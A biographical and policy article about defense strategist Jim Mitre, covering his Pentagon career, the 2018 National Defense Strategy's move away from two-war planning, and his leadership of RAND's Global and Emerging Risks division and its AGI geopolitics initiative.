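# Jim Mitre's career, from US defense strategy to RAND's work on artificial general intelligence

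## Education, early career and posts in the Pentagon

Jim Mitre is an American defense strategist and the senior vice president and chief research officer of RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. He started in the post on January 12, 2026. He leads RAND's US-based research, sets its priorities and upholds the institution's standards for quality and independence (RAND, 2026).

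At the Pentagon, Mitre was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS). An NDS is the Defense Department's main statement of which threats and missions come first, and it has a classified version and a public summary. At RAND, he has written and testified about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In a June 2025 talk, he compared AGI to a team of geniuses working in tandem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by the research company NSI. He trained in business and law, and his first known job in AI began in late 2021.

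### Business, law and the SITE Institute

Mitre earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from the University of Michigan in 2000 and a law degree from the University of Virginia in 2006. Both dates come from *Jim Mitre*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he was a fellow in 2009–10.

The official biographies omit Mitre's year of legal study at New York University. In April 2004, the Center on Law and Security introduced him in *The NYU Review of Law and Security* as a first-year law student at the university and one of the center's research assistants, studying how well military, criminal and civil law deter terrorism. He received his law degree from Virginia in 2006. Since an American law degree normally takes three years, the dates suggest that he transferred after his first year.

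Before law school he worked at the SITE (Search for International Terrorist Entities) Institute, a small private counterterrorism group in Washington. SITE collected and translated propaganda, training manuals and online chatter from terrorist groups, and supplied the results to government, the press and paying subscribers. The New York Times reported in 2004 that the group relied on government contracts and corporate clients, as quoted in SourceWatch's *SITE Institute*.

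Mitre's biographies, including those in RAND's announcement and NSI's speaker notes, call him a co-founder of SITE. The description dates back at least to the CNAS fellowship. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, so several that agree are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Other accounts name two founders, Rita Katz and Josh Devon, who had worked together at an older terrorism research group, the Investigative Project. SITE's own website listed Katz as director and co-founder and Devon as senior analyst and co-founder in October 2007, when SourceWatch's editors copied its staff list. Mitre had left by then, so his absence from the list is no surprise, but neither entry names him as a fellow founder. Powerbase's *SITE Institute* also credits Katz and Devon alone and describes Mitre as an analyst, a label taken from an article he published in December 2002. Powerbase is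 a partisan wiki hostile to SITE, but its editors cite documents on this point that anyone can check. The NYU notice of 2004, which is closer to Mitre's time at SITE than any of these accounts, says only that he "previously worked at the SITE Institute where he investigated terrorist organizations."

One detail in Powerbase's account supports calling Mitre a co-founder. SITE's tax return for 2003 lists a third board member who worked full time at the institute until August of that year, about when Mitre must have started law school at NYU. The member's name is not disclosed, so it is only a guess that this was Mitre. If it was, "co-founder" would be a fair description, since he sat on the board when the organization was about a year old. He was certainly at SITE very early. The group registered its web address on July 1, 2002, and by the end of October he had published an article with Devon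 in *National Review Online* about a man they accused of funding terrorism.

In December, Mitre published a second article, this time with Katz. In *Hamas and al Qaeda*, Katz and Mitre (2002) argued that al Qaeda's American money came from the same source as Hamas's, and that the US government therefore could not cut it off without shutting down Hamas's financiers.

### Into the Office of the Secretary of Defense

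Mitre joined the Defense Department in 2007 as a Presidential Management Fellow. The fellowship was then the federal government's main route in for people with new graduate degrees. Fellows received two-year appointments and rotated through several offices, after which an agency could keep them on. Mitre's home agency was the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the mainly civilian staff that helps the defense secretary set policy, plans and budgets.

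*Jim Mitre* (2018), a speaker's biography from the policy institute ICAS, has the fullest list of his assignments. He worked on Afghanistan and on African affairs in OSD's policy branch. He served in Kabul, in the US embassy's political-military section, and in Nairobi, at the Kenya-US Liaison Office, through which the American military deals with Kenya's. His other two assignments were in the State Department office that directs foreign aid and the office of the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief budget official. The biographies don't include how long each assignment lasted or what he did in it.

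By 2009–10 he had a permanent job as a foreign affairs specialist in OSD's policy branch, responsible for global defense posture, which covers where US forces are based, in what strength, and on what terms with the host country. According to ICAS's biography, Mitre led the development of the department's approach to posture in the Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East. At the time of the CNAS fellowship he was also working on the Quadrennial Defense Review, the study of strategy and forces that Congress then required every four years. The NDS later replaced the review, so Mitre had seen one full round of the older process in a junior role before he ran the new one.

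In its announcement, RAND credits him with more than a decade in "senior roles" at the department. The length is about right, but "senior" does not fit the early years, when he was a fellow and then a desk specialist, so NSI's wording, "multiple roles," is more accurate.

### Strategy and Force Development

His next known job was director for analysis, in which he developed defense planning scenarios and assessed how future forces would perform in them. A planning scenario describes a possible war in detail, including who attacks whom and in what year, how much warning the United States gets, and which allies take part. Analysts use games or computer models to test the forces that the armed services expect to have by that year and find out where they fall short. The services use the results to argue for money. An aircraft or ship that does badly in the agreed scenarios is harder to defend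 in a budget, so the services also argue over which scenarios to use.

This work belonged to Strategy and Force Development, the OSD policy office responsible for defense strategy, strategic analysis and planning the future force. It drafts the NDS and prepares both the scenarios and the classified guidance that directs the services' planning and budgeting. The three jobs depend on each other, because a strategy that puts one enemy first has little effect if the services keep testing their forces against another.

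Mitre rose to be the office's principal director, the deputy to its head. For a time he led the office as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense.

The biographies give different titles for Mitre's acting post. ICAS's version, last modified on October 1, 2018, lists him as "Acting Deputy Secretary of Defense for Strategy & Force Development," a position that does not exist. The deputy secretary of defense is the second-ranking official in the whole department, and the title is not tied to a single office. Patrick Shanahan held it in October 2018. NSI's notes have the correct form, "acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for strategy and force development." A deputy assistant secretary ranks three levels below the deputy secretary, after the under secretaries and assistant secretaries. The rest of ICAS's biography agrees with the other sources, and its date puts Mitre in the acting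 post in the autumn of 2018, some months after the strategy came out.

### Govini

He left the Pentagon between that October and the following May. On May 16, 2019, he spoke at a US-Swedish defense industry conference as an employee of Govini, a company that sells data analysis to the US military. His slides, *National Defense Strategy Capability Development Approach* (Mitre, 2019), covered the strategy he had just worked on. They listed eight kinds of military capability that the strategy prioritized, including "advanced autonomous systems," and ended with its statement that success goes to the country that integrates a new technology better, even if another country develops it first.

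Those slides give his title as "Senior Vice President for Strategy & Analysis," while Defense One's *Author Archive*, RAND and NSI list him as "Chief Strategy Officer." He most likely held both titles, one after the other. The Defense One entry accompanies an article he wrote with Mara Karlin on questions for the Air Force's new chief of staff, a post that changed hands in August 2020, more than a year after the Swedish conference. He was also an adjunct researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does studies for the Pentagon.

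Govini described itself as a "decision science company" working with data and machine learning. Its customers in the department used its software to study supply chains, the industrial base and the balance of spending across programs. In 2019 the Pentagon gave it a five-year contract worth up to $400 million. Mitre had run the production of the NDS, and Govini advertised its products as helping to carry out the strategy's core tenets. According to RAND, he advised national security leaders on using data in strategy and decisions. The job is the first sign in his career of an interest in data itself, though there is no evidence that he worked directly on the company's machine learning.

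### The data and AI post

Mitre returned to the Pentagon in 2021 or shortly before as senior adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks. Later biographies add "for data and artificial intelligence" to the title. The best evidence of what he did there is two memos that Hicks signed, which the Department of Defense published as *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

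In the first, from December 8, 2021, Hicks created the position of chief digital and AI officer, who would report directly to her. The department already had the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which ran AI projects, the Defense Digital Service, an in-house team of software specialists, and a chief data officer, who looked after its data. Hicks wanted them under one official. She ordered "Mr. James Mitre, Senior Advisor to the Deputy Secretary of Defense," to bring her a plan for this by January 15, 2022. He was to work on it with the affected parts of the department, congressional staff and outside experts. The new office had to open on February 1 and be complete by June 1.

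Part of the difficulty was legal. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the chief data officer to report through the department's chief information officer, so Hicks could not simply move the post. Instead, she had the data officer work with the new office from day to day while still reporting through the chief information officer. In her second memo, of February 1, 2022, she asked for a draft bill to change the law. She also brought in the comptroller's analytics office and made the new organization responsible for the department's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI. It is unclear how much of this came from Mitre's plan, since Hicks did not mention the plan in the second memo.

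The office opened on time under an acting chief, John Sherman, who remained chief information officer. Mitre was to work with him to bring the office to full strength, according to a trade press report from that week, FedScoop's *John Sherman tapped to be acting chief digital and AI officer*. One online profile, me.sh's *Jim Mitre*, lists Mitre as "Acting Deputy Chief Digital and AI Officer." He may have held that title, but neither memo includes it, and the profile is weak evidence because it cites no sources and counts his job at Govini among his Defense Department positions.

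Neither memo gives a starting date for the adviser post, so official documents establish only that Mitre held it by December 8, 2021. On June 8, 2022, he and Hicks appeared together at the department's Digital and AI Symposium, and the caption to the official video, DVIDS's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Dr. Kathleen Hicks discusses advances in AI* (2022), describes him as a "former Senior Advisor." The symposium took place one week after the deadline for completing the office, which suggests that Hicks had brought him in for that task and that he left when it was done or nearly done.

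His first known job in AI was to work out who should report to whom, which powers the new office needed and how soon it could open, so that the military could make better use of software it had or could soon buy. Nothing in the two memos concerns AGI. He then moved to RAND, where he first directed its International Security and Defense Policy Program.

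## The 2018 National Defense Strategy and the end of two-war planning

Mitre helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy four years before he planned the Pentagon's new AI office. Under the strategy, the department stopped preparing to fight two regional wars at once. Mitre defended this change in print about a year later, and strategists still disagree about whether it was wise.

### Who made the strategy

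Congress wanted a classified strategy because it thought earlier public reviews had been vague about trade-offs, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Those reviews averaged 86 pages, while the published versions of the National Defense Strategy average 18, so much of what Mitre worked on is still secret.

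The best evidence of Mitre's part in the strategy is the Department of Defense's *January Message to the DoD Team*, which Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan sent to all staff in January 2018. Shanahan thanked Mitre, Chris Dougherty and Lieutenant Colonel "Buzz" Phillips, all from Strategy and Force Development. He wrote that they had developed the language of the classified text over seven months and had worked with the White House to keep it in line with the president's National Security Strategy, which came out a month earlier. He didn't say which of the three wrote what, or mention Mitre's title of executive director, which appears in later accounts such as Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon’s new defense strategy is out* (2022).

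Elbridge Colby, not Mitre, led the team. Colby was then deputy assistant secretary of defense for strategy and force development. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Colby (2019) said that he had led civilian and military officials from several parts of the department. He reported to Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and to two successive deputy secretaries, Robert Work and Shanahan. Mattis held long sessions with the team and settled the hardest questions himself, in close consultation with Shanahan.

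Other officials had many chances to object. Heather Wilson, the Air Force secretary, recalled that the last draft she reviewed was roughly the sixty-sixth. Outside experts attacked the drafts as an opponent might, and the team drew on wargames. Colby insisted that the result was still the leaders' judgment and not a consensus text. Mattis therefore presumably made the decision to drop the two-war rule, and Mitre helped put it into words and get the document through all those drafts. Colby held his post during 2017 and 2018, so Mitre, who was acting head of the office in the autumn of 2018, most likely took over when Colby left.

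### China and Russia first

The Department of Defense's public *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) named long-term competition with China and Russia as the Pentagon's "principal priorities" and ranked rivalry between states above terrorism. The Pentagon still planned to deter North Korea and Iran and to fight terrorist groups, but at lower cost.

Colby explained the military reasoning to the senators. China or Russia might quickly seize the territory of an ally or partner, such as Taiwan or the Baltic states, and then extend its air defenses and missiles over it. Driving the invader out could be so bloody, and carry such a risk of nuclear war, that the United States and its allies would give up. The United States had spent months building up an overwhelming force before it attacked Iraq in 1991. China and Russia had studied that war, and Colby warned that the United States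 might lose a new one before it finished its buildup. He wanted forces that could fight from the start, without first winning control of the air and sea, and slow the invasion until reinforcements arrived.

Mitre gave the same account in his 2019 slides for the Swedish conference. He described the problem as an eroding military advantage over China and Russia, and the solution as "combat-credible forward forces" to blunt an attack. He used "lethal" to mean a force able to destroy massed enemy units from the start of a conflict, even in areas the enemy contested.

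AI was a small part of the strategy. The Department of Defense listed it with robotics, hypersonic weapons, biotechnology and other technologies that it expected to decide future wars, and promised to invest broadly in military uses of AI. The strategy also warned that many of the advances would come from commercial companies, so rival states and non-state groups would get them too.

### What a force planning construct does

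The most disputed change was to the force planning construct, the rule stating how many conflicts, and of what kind, the US military must be built to handle at once. *US Defense Policy and Strategic Guidance for a Multi-Theater Military*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, points out that such a rule describes the force policymakers want in the future, which may differ a good deal from the one they have. Planners take the wars named in the rule and work out the units, ships, aircraft and munitions that each would need. The timing of the wars can matter as much as their size, because the same transport aircraft can serve in both if one war follows the other, but the Pentagon has to buy more if they overlap.

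After the Cold War, American planners prepared for two similar wars. In each, a country such as Iraq or North Korea would invade a weaker neighbor with an armored force, and the United States would rush in troops to stop it. The second set of forces was meant to keep one enemy from taking advantage while the United States fought the other. In 1997 the Pentagon called the ability to fight both wars "the sine qua non of a superpower."

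Successive administrations changed the rule, as historian Hal Brands of Johns Hopkins University and defense analyst Evan Braden Montgomery recount in *One War Is Not Enough*, their 2020 critique of the strategy. The 2012 wording comes from the Heritage Foundation's *The Measure of a Superpower*.

| Rule | Main war | Elsewhere at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Defeat a regional enemy | Defeat a second regional enemy, at once or nearly so |
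| 2001 | Overthrow an enemy government | Defeat aggression in a second region and run several smaller operations |
| 2012 | Defeat an aggressor in one region | Deny a second aggressor its aims, or make it pay an unacceptable price |
| 2018 | Defeat aggression by a major power | Deter opportunistic aggression and disrupt imminent terrorist attacks and threats from weapons of mass destruction |

The 2018 strategy planned for a far stronger main enemy than before and gave US forces a much lighter task in the second region. They had only to deter a second aggressor there, whereas even in 2012 they had to be able to fight one in some fashion. Critics call this the one-war standard.

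### Russia in the Baltics, Iran in the Gulf

Suppose that Russia has invaded the Baltic states and US forces are fighting there when Iran attacks one of its neighbors in the Gulf.

Under the two-war standard, the Pentagon should already have a second set of forces large enough to stop and defeat the Iranian attack while the Baltic war goes on, as well as the aircraft and ships to supply both wars. (Planners were never sure about the transport, which is one reason they allowed for wars that were only nearly simultaneous.) But the planners had sized each half of the force against an enemy like Iraq, which couldn't do much to keep American forces out of the region. Russia could, so the United States might have enough forces to beat Iran and still lose to Russia in the Baltics.

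Under the 2018 rule, the Baltic war comes first in the budget. US forces must be able to survive Russian missiles and stop the invasion before Russia can secure its gains. In the Gulf their task was to deter Iran, but in this example Iran has attacked anyway, and the public wording sets no standard for what US forces should be able to do next. The president could send whatever forces are left, wait until the Baltic war is over, or leave the Gulf states to defend themselves.

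Colby accepted that risk. He told the senators that being able to fight two wars was good, but less important than winning the main one. If the United States lost to China or Russia, he said, success anywhere else would be "either fleeting or futile."

### Mitre's defense of the change

Mitre made his own case in "A Eulogy for the Two-War Construct," published in the winter 2019 issue of *The Washington Quarterly*. Brands and Montgomery quote him as writing that the Pentagon would stop planning for two big wars at once against "mid-tier enemies" and concentrate on defeating one great power.

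He also criticized the old way of judging whether the military was good enough. In passages that AEI quotes, he argued that US forces had to succeed in "a broader range of scenarios and conditions" because their adversaries had become more capable and more varied. Having enough forces for a few narrowly defined scenarios could no longer be the department's "primary metric for decision." A force large enough for the two wars in its planning scenarios can still be badly prepared for a war that begins differently. Mitre knew the method firsthand, having written and tested such scenarios as the office's director for analysis.

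He wrote that giving priority to a great power "does not remove the necessity to deter an opportunistic aggressor" from starting a second war. Brands and Montgomery cite the same page of his article for the view that this deterrence depends on how well US forces perform in the first war.

### The objection that one war invites another

Brands and Montgomery agree with much of this. They accept that a war with China or Russia would take up most of America's combat power and transport, and that the Pentagon could not fight a second war with the money it had. They also see a bureaucratic use for a blunt one-war standard. Defense secretaries had worried about great powers for years while the department held on to older weapons and put the size of the force first, and the standard made it clear that this had to stop.

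Brands and Montgomery object that a one-war force could itself make a second war more likely. If the United States were fighting in the Baltics and Iran's leaders knew it had no forces left to send, that would be their best chance to attack. Brands and Montgomery consider three ways supporters of the one-war rule hope to avoid this, and find all of them weak.

Brands and Montgomery cite Mitre for the remedy of demonstration, the idea that other enemies will hold back if they see US forces win the first war quickly. They reply that a war also exposes weaknesses and lets rivals study how Americans fight. If the United States stopped a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, that would prove little about whether it could stop Russian irregulars in Eastern Europe. Even in victory, it would lose ships, aircraft and skilled people that it could not quickly replace, leaving it weaker just when it had to deter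 someone else.

Delay means finishing one war before turning to the next. In the Baltic example, the United States would beat Russia and then push Iran back. By then Iran would have had time to secure its gains, and the 2018 strategy rests on the idea that undoing a conquest is far harder than preventing it. Delay also makes sense only if the more important war comes first. If US forces were already fighting Iran when China attacked Taiwan, the president would have to break off the war in the Gulf or face China with a weakened force.

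The United States could avoid that trap through discipline, by staying out of wars with regional powers. Brands and Montgomery doubt that it could maintain that discipline, given its record. They also think that refusing to fight Iran or North Korea except after some extreme provocation would come close to giving up on deterring them.

They also expect trouble in peacetime, because a president who knows that any war will use up the whole force may be afraid to threaten one. A one-war military could then in practice become a "zero-war" one. Mara Karlin, who later wrote an article with Mitre, had made the same point to the Senate in November 2017, two months before the strategy came out.

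Brands and Montgomery favor a force for one and a half wars, able to defeat a great power and fight a regional power at about the same time. They cite an estimate by the National Defense Strategy Commission, a panel chartered by Congress, that a force for more than one war would need real spending growth of at least 3 to 5 percent a year for five years or more. They prefer this to the alternative of giving up some of America's commitments abroad.

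Mitre's sentence about the opportunistic aggressor answers only part of this argument. It predates Brands and Montgomery's article, so it is not a reply to them, but it does show that the strategy's drafters had not forgotten about a second enemy. Brands and Montgomery know that the Pentagon wants to deter a second aggressor. They ask what it would use to do so. The answer they find in Mitre's article is that the United States would deter the second aggressor by performing well in the first war, but this might use up the forces needed for the second. Mitre and Colby have a stronger argument about priorities. If the budget is fixed, every unit kept for the Gulf takes money that could have gone to the Baltics or Taiwan. Brands and Montgomery avoid this tradeoff by asking for a larger budget, so much of the disagreement is about whether Congress would provide one.

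The classified strategy may contain a better answer, but the commission, which Colby said had "unparalleled access" to the department, doubted that the Pentagon had the plans, concepts and resources to meet the strategy's objectives.

### Mitre on the 2022 strategy

The Biden administration kept the rule in its 2022 strategy, planning to win one conflict while deterring opportunistic aggression elsewhere. AEI complains that the Pentagon did not specify in 2018 or 2022 which forces would do the deterring.

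Mitre, by then at RAND, told Breaking Defense that the new strategy was "fundamentally sound and logically supported," but he questioned whether the Pentagon could carry it out soon enough to keep China from starting a war within a few years. The department planned to be a "fast follower" in AI and other fields led by commercial companies. Mitre noted that officials had promised closer ties with such companies since about 2015, and that the strategy had no clear way across the "valley of death," the funding gap between research and regular purchasing where many new technologies die.

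He also blamed Congress. "There's too many programs that are sacred cows," he said, and too many people who treat any cut in US forces anywhere as an unacceptable risk. This follows from his 2019 argument, since a strategy that puts one war first works only if someone accepts more risk elsewhere. He later proposed that a defense strategy also be judged by how well it handles AGI.

### The second war since 2022

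The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East strengthened the case for planning for more than one conflict. AEI, where Brands is also a scholar, made that case before the 2026 strategy came out. It proposed a force able to do five things at once: defend the homeland, maintain nuclear deterrence, defeat China in a possibly long war, lead a mostly European force against Russia, and carry out limited operations in the Middle East. In the Baltic example, this proposal would give the Pentagon a definite task in the Gulf, though a smaller one than defeating Iran outright. AEI says this is not a return to the two-war standard, because no two of the likely wars would be alike. Mitre's view is similar, and AEI quotes him to show that even the 2018 rule was not strictly for one war.

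AEI also found a gap in the Pentagon's war plans for using its existing forces. Each plan generally covers a single conflict, so two plans carried out together might require the same units. The department leaves that problem to planning in a crisis, when there is little time to solve it. AEI admits that the present military is too small for its proposal, and wants to prioritize China until the larger force exists.

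In *The Next National Defense Strategy*, Hoffman (2025) criticized proposals to bring back the two-war standard. He preferred to size the force by ranking its missions, given a national debt of $36 trillion and annual interest payments heading past $1 trillion.

The Trump administration released its new strategy on January 23, 2026. It put defense of the homeland first and deterring China second. It also described a "simultaneity problem," the danger that several opponents might "act together in a coordinated or opportunistic fashion," as quoted in Defense.info's *Restoring Strategic Coherence*. To address this, the strategy called for allies to do more. European countries would lead against Russia, with US support, and Israel and the Gulf states would do more against Iran.

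Analysts disagree about how to describe this. CSIS interprets it as the familiar two-conflict rule, with the second conflict left to allies. Mark Montgomery, in his Ronald Reagan Institute essay *Simultaneity*, reads it as an admission that the United States cannot realistically plan to fight two major wars at once. The two readings are compatible because CSIS includes wars fought by allies, while Montgomery counts only those fought by the United States. In the Baltic example, Europeans would now do most of the fighting against Russia, one of the two great powers that the 2018 force was meant to be able to defeat.

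The 2026 strategy answers the question left open in 2018, who would fight a second war, by turning to allies. Brands and Montgomery had considered the same answer, which they called outsourcing, and rejected it. They wrote that Washington had tried for seventy years to hand over regional defense, but its allies had lacked the money and unity to take it on. AEI is more hopeful about Europe and South Korea but expects new allied forces to take many years, and until they are ready there is no army to fight the second war.

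The argument went on through 2026. In June, *Wartime Footing* (Byman, 2026) called for a new two-war rule, this time for Asia and Europe. In September, the Pentagon sent Congress a progress report on its strategy. According to *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026), officials listed their accomplishments but glossed over depleted arsenals and a quiet retreat from the defense of Europe.

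## Leading RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division

Mitre had been at RAND for less than a year when he commented on the 2022 strategy. RAND began just after the Second World War with Air Force money that had few conditions. By 2023 it had nearly 2,000 employees, according to *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Schneider's interview with RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Its revenue in fiscal year 2025 was $469.7 million, and figures in RAND's *How We're Funded* show that nearly 40 percent of that came from the Air Force, the Army, the defense secretary's office and other national security agencies. One client was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Mitre had helped plan.

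Mitre moved up from the International Security and Defense Policy Program, part of RAND's National Security Research Division, to become the first vice president and director of a new division, Global and Emerging Risks. When RAND promoted him in 2026, it credited him with leading research on strategy, emerging technology and global risk, but gave no dates for either job.

### Why RAND created the division

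RAND created the division between Mitre's arrival in 2022 and the autumn of 2024, when it advertised for an associate director to work under the division's head. RAND wrote in the advertisement, *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)*, that global and emerging risks exceed "the responsibility of any one nation, let alone government or department."

Most of RAND's income comes from commissioned research. The Air Force pays it to study air power and the Army pays it to study land forces, but no agency is responsible for a technology that might help a terrorist make a pathogen and also shift the balance of power with China. RAND therefore set up the division as a "crossroads" that could draw on experts from all its other divisions. It relies on donors to fund research on questions that are too big, too complex or too new for its clients.

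The division's subjects probably reflect Matheny's priorities at least as much as Mitre's. Earlier in his career, Matheny worked on detecting biological weapons at the research agency of the US intelligence services. He told Schneider that some of RAND's early staff had turned down pensions because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they could retire. He said the people at RAND who still felt such urgency included those working on AI, biosecurity and Taiwan. AI, biological threats and China all became subjects of the division.

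The division's present centers and programs, as RAND lists them, are these:

| Center or program | Subject | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Security of advanced AI, computing power, biological threats | Sella Nevo |
| Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | How governments should prepare for AGI | Joel Predd |
| China Research Center | China's politics, economy, diplomacy and science | Jude Blanchette |
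| Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy | America's broad aims abroad | Miranda Priebe |
| Pardee Center | Long-range policy and decisions under deep uncertainty | Nidhi Kalra |
| Forecasting Initiative | Forecasting methods | Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo |

The division also has research chairs for China, Korea, Israel, and Russia and Eurasia, among others. In 2024, its list of centers included a Center for Climate and Energy Futures. That center is no longer listed, but climate is still part of the division's stated mission.

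The AI center builds on the division's first two centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. Its staff study how to protect advanced AI systems from theft and misuse, how much computing power such systems need, and how to detect an outbreak of an unknown pathogen early. They also study "mirror life," a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants.

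Blanchette became the China center's first director in December 2024. According to RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024), the center focuses on how China's leaders make decisions, the country's domestic problems, and nonmilitary competition. The 2018 strategy, by contrast, treated China mainly as a military rival.

Leading the division is partly a fundraising job. When RAND looked for Mitre's successor, it wanted someone to manage the division's strategy, staff, finances and research quality, represent it to heads of state, and cultivate donors. In its advertisement for the post, *Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, RAND asked for a "proven track record of philanthropic fund raising."

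### The Geopolitics of AGI Initiative

AI was one of the division's main subjects because it was developing quickly and had many uses. In December 2023, RAND gave AGI its own program, the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. AGI did not yet exist, unlike the software Mitre had dealt with in his last Pentagon job.

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that the initiative's one question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. To answer it, RAND brought together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional experts. The question needs this mix because an engineer, for instance, may be able to judge whether an AI system could find hidden submarines, but can't say what Russia's leaders would do if they believed it could. The researchers try to identify what AGI would make possible, work out the consequences for military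 operations and world politics, and then compare policies.

Mitre and Predd treat AI that can replace or outdo people as "a technically credible possibility," because they think it is too dangerous to assume that AGI is impossible. If the government did so and was wrong, it would have no ideas ready when it needed them. They don't predict when AGI will arrive, and they accept that its technical route and consequences are uncertain and that it may never come.

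They also argue that the AGI threshold may be impossible to identify, but that increasingly advanced AI will change economies, armed forces and societies whether or not a company ever crosses it. Much of the preparation would then be useful anyway.

This is a good case for research, which is inexpensive relative to the harm of being caught unprepared. It is a weaker guide to expensive decisions, such as whether to move money out of ships and aircraft or restrict an industry. To make those decisions, a government needs some view of how likely AGI is and how soon it might come.

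The initiative tests policies through exercises called Day After AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants face a crisis for American security or the economy that also signals that AI is about to transform the world. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the group in working out what the crisis means. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

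RAND has long specialized in games of this kind. Matheny recalled asking Andrew Marshall, a RAND veteran who went on to run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Matheny suggested game theory and deterrence theory, but Marshall chose war games because they made decision makers notice that their assumptions were unrealistic.

Mitre and Predd started a newsletter, also called *Geopolitics of AGI*, in 2025. They described it as an experiment in publishing ideas faster than RAND's longer studies allow. They also wrote the initiative's paper on five hard national security problems. Mitre testified to the Senate about AGI.

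### Essays on the race to AGI

On September 24, 2025, the initiative and Perry World House, a global policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, released *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five essays. Mitre edited it with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Natalia Henry, Emma Borden and Predd. The contributors disagree about whether a race between the United States and China would make war more likely, and about why. The essays present the contributors' own views, and the editors changed them only lightly and didn't ask for a common definition of AGI or of a race.

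Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments will know little about what their rivals have built or intend to do with it, and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster race could therefore be safer, provided it was also more open, because it would shorten this period and give countries a shared understanding of the risks. Once AGI exists, it might help governments predict each other's behavior.

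Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is the danger. He argues that companies under pressure from competitors already cut corners on safety and security, and that the damage will grow as the systems become more capable. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. He expects the same progress to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

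Kreps's argument works only if the race is open as well as fast. This is its weak point, since a country that fears losing has good reason to hide its progress. Mitre and the other editors raise the same difficulty in their introduction, where they write that the dispute will probably depend on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes openness less likely.

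James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asks whether AGI could end the nuclear standoff. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons at once, and it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country made far richer and stronger by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that individuals and small groups might use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or to turn a society against itself.

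RAND's Karl Mueller argues that Fearon's conclusion may not be enough to keep the peace, because leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them, they may attack first, even if no such power is possible.

The editors praise several of the essays but don't choose between them. Two months earlier, Mitre had given his own account of the competition in a *Foreign Affairs* article with Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief. They described five separate races between the United States and China.

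### Donors and the question of independence

RAND funds the AGI initiative with gifts and its own operating income. According to the essay collection, the initiative's supporters include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the grantmakers Longview, Founders Pledge, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

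Four gifts from Open Philanthropy to RAND total $24.5 million, and Matheny decided how to spend each one. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million, which he used for a technology policy training program and a research fund. That October it gave another $10.5 million, described in its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The AGI initiative began two months later, but there is no evidence that the gift paid for the launch. A later gift of $6 million went to the Technology and Security Policy Center, which housed the initiative, according to Open Philanthropy. In May 2025 it gave $2.5 million more, partly for a new center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

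Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, challenged RAND's independence in September 2024. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he alleged that RAND had played an outsized part in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that established AI companies would benefit from it. As evidence, he noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's technology center, had made to a Senate subcommittee the month before. Cruz also listed Open Philanthropy's gifts and personal ties, including a role Matheny had held in the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic.

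Cruz's evidence is uneven. The match with Alstott's testimony suggests that RAND had influence, but RAND exists to give officials advice they might adopt. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though there was a financial connection through Moskovitz, a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. He moved that stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Much of the letter is about a different accusation, that the Biden administration used RAND's work to censor social media, and the allegations about AI don't concern Mitre.

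Cruz acknowledged that a RAND spokesperson had described its role in the order as making initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations." Matheny had told Schneider something similar about government clients in 2023, saying that the client owns the question but "We own the results."

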